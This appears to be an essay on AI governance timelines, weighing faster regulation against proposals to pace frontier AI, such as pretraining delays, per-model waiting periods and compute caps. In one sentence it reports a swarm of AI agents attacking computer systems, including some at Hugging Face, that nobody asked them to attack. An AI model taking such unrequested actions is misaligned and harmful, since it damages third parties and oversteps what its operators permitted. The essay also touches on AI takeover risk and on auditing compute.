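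Congress is also short of time. *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that by mid-September the window to act before the midterm elections was "essentially shut". The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill it hasn't passed by then will lapse, and its sponsors would have to start again.

Suppose that somebody introduces Kelly's plan as a bill that month and that it becomes law in eleven months, as the Take It Down Act did. With six more months for the standards, they would come out around June 2028. In those 17 months, at 3.6 months per doubling, the time horizon would grow by a factor of

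$$2^{17/3.6}\approx 26$$

This timetable is optimistic, because the Take It Down Act was narrow and popular. Even so, passing the statute takes almost twice as long as writing the standards, and the agencies' deadline does not speed up passage.

### Regulators with AI of their own

If AI speeds up developers, it might also speed up the officials who regulate them. Nick Caputo, who studies AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, describes bureaucracy as society's system for "perceiving, reasoning, deciding, and remembering at scale", and expects AI to improve all four. AI could also make agencies easier to scrutinise. The economist James Broughel quotes and responds to this argument in *A Busier Government, Not a Better One* (Broughel, 2026).

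Broughel accepts that AI will let agencies do more, but thinks their main problem is incentives. One of his examples is the public comments that American agencies must consider before they issue a rule. GAO surveyed 52 offices that write rules, and almost all said that comments had led to at least some substantive changes. A detailed comment used to take a lot of work, which was a sign that the sender had something at stake and knew the subject. AI removes most of that work, so officials may start to discount all detailed comments, and people with real knowledge may stop sending them. The comment process was vulnerable even before generative AI. New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on a 2017 internet rule were fabricated.

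Broughel also doubts that agencies' published reasons are always their real ones. If officials have already decided what they want, AI will help them write a more convincing justification. Caputo replies that Congress, courts and the public could use AI to check the agencies' work, but agrees that this would probably require legal reforms too.

Broughel's objection is strong for rule-making, where agencies have to weigh competing interests, but weaker for testing models. The American testing centre is so small that lack of capacity is a constraint, and software that ran more tests would help even if nobody's incentives changed.

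The time AI could save on a rule has a limit. Take a rule that needs four years, and suppose that half of that is work AI can do ten times as fast, such as reading studies and drafting text. The other half goes on negotiation, review and waiting for a decision. The total in months would be

$$\frac{24}{10}+24=26.4$$

and could never fall below 24, however good the AI became. The half is only an assumption, but no software can stop a rule from stalling when managers' priorities change.

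A related proposal, from Banifatemi and Yee Amezaga's *Agile AI governance*, is to replace periodic audits with continuous, automated monitoring. (Banifatemi works for Cognizant, which offers a monitoring product of this kind.) Monitoring would reveal problems sooner, but an official would still need the power to act on them.

### Why six weeks might gain three days

Amodei made the case for slowing down in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He had changed his mind because AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI had sped up progress since about the summer, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack, including some at the AI company Hugging Face. He proposed embedded evaluators, then limits agreed among companies in democratic countries, then coordination with governments such as China's. He thought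 the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, but he believes an extra year or two with today's models could greatly reduce the risk.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. The company wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic is also moving more than 100 staff to safety work.

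Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

The estimate comes from the group's simulation of AI progress, in which better AI speeds up the research that leads to still better AI. Lifland compared when dangerous capabilities arrive with and without the delay. The important assumption is that only the pretraining run stops. Researchers keep improving their methods during the six weeks, with help from existing models, so the run can start in January with better methods than it would have had in November. This recovers most of the lost time, so the estimated delay in dangerous capabilities is only two to three days, or 5–7% of the 42 days that Anthropic gave up.

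The estimate is uncertain, like any such forecast. Lifland thinks it is slightly too low, and it covers only the postponed run, not the transfer of staff. The forecasters also want a much longer slowdown, so they have some reason to find this one inadequate. But their basic point is convincing, because a company that keeps doing research is still advancing. The six weeks may help safety work on this model, which was Anthropic's stated purpose, more than they help legislators.

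A repeated delay slows development more, because each model helps build the next and the waits accumulate. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve future ones, a period that could grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Amodei wants a law to require 60 to 90 days at first. Lifland estimates that if companies kept to 14 days throughout, full automation of AI research would arrive about two weeks later, and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. With 60 to 90 days, the first would arrive about two months later and the second three and a half to five months later.

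Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a stronger way to slow development, which is to let a company use no more than 15% of its computing power for capabilities research. In their example, a company without a cap uses 64%. They roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay the most explosive phase of AI progress by a year. An auditor would have to check how each company used its computers. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that waiting periods need the same checks, since a company could otherwise break the rule on unmonitored computers.

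### Who would use the time?

Slowing frontier AI development would not by itself provide more inspectors. In *Pacing AI won't solve the governance gap* (2026), a guest column for SiliconANGLE, Emre Kazim compares AI with the arms control agreements of 1972, in which neither superpower would accept the other's word and each monitored the other by satellite. Kazim thinks independent verification can work even in a market that rewards speed, whereas restraint requires companies to act against their own interests. It is also unclear who would decide the right pace. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) expects governments to try some form of pacing soon but complains that nobody knows what it would mean in practice.

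Governments could waste the extra time, as Congress did with cars, because a slowdown that made AI seem safer might ease the pressure on legislators. Larsen and Dean partly accept this objection. They expect a year's delay would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use that year to set up a more durable system. Some slowdown proposals would also build part of that system, because a cap on computing would put auditors in place who know what companies are doing.

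The other common objection is that China could catch up. Amodei estimates that the best American models are usually no more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so a year's slowdown could use up the whole lead. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that the lead in months matters less than computing power, and that the United States has about nine times as much of it as China. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) adds that an American slowdown would also slow Chinese companies, which would have weaker American models to learn from and fewer new methods to steal. That is plausible as long as export controls on chips hold. But Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than any American lead, and so would probably require an agreement with China.

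### What each proposal gains and gives up

The first five rows show estimates of how much sooner a rule could arrive or change, and the last four show estimates of how much later dangerous AI would arrive.

| Proposal | Time it might gain | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Soft law | Most of the time needed to enact a rule, but none of the time to enforce it | Certainty that companies will comply |
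| Six-month deadline for standards | Up to 3½ years compared with GAO's average, once a statute has passed | Most of the usual consultation |
| Default rules | The wait after a missed deadline | A rule fitted to the problem |
| Duties triggered by capabilities | The time needed to amend an outdated threshold | Companies' ability to know their duties in advance |
| AI-assisted agencies | Perhaps a year or two for each major rule | Some accountability, if public comments lose their value |
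| Six-week pretraining delay | 2–3 days | Public accountability, since the company decides |
| 14-day wait for each model | 2–4 weeks | The same, while it stays voluntary |
| 60–90-day wait for each model | 2–5 months | Some of the benefits of faster research |
| 15% cap on computing for capabilities research | About a year | Secrecy about computing, and perhaps part of the lead over China |

Faster governance and slower development can support each other. A one-year slowdown would give governments enough time to introduce a law like California's SB 53 and bring it into effect, but less than a third of the time the EU took to make its AI Act. Faster procedures would let governments do more during a slowdown of any length.

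However, the larger slowdowns need governments to act first. A company can adopt a 14-day wait on its own, but if it alone kept to a 15% cap, it would soon fall behind its rivals. Amodei notes that some forms of coordination between companies are "legally challenging" without government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back products. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI has echoed Anthropic's call for guardrails, so the two companies might accept a common limit. They would still need Congress to legislate that limit or the administration to permit it.
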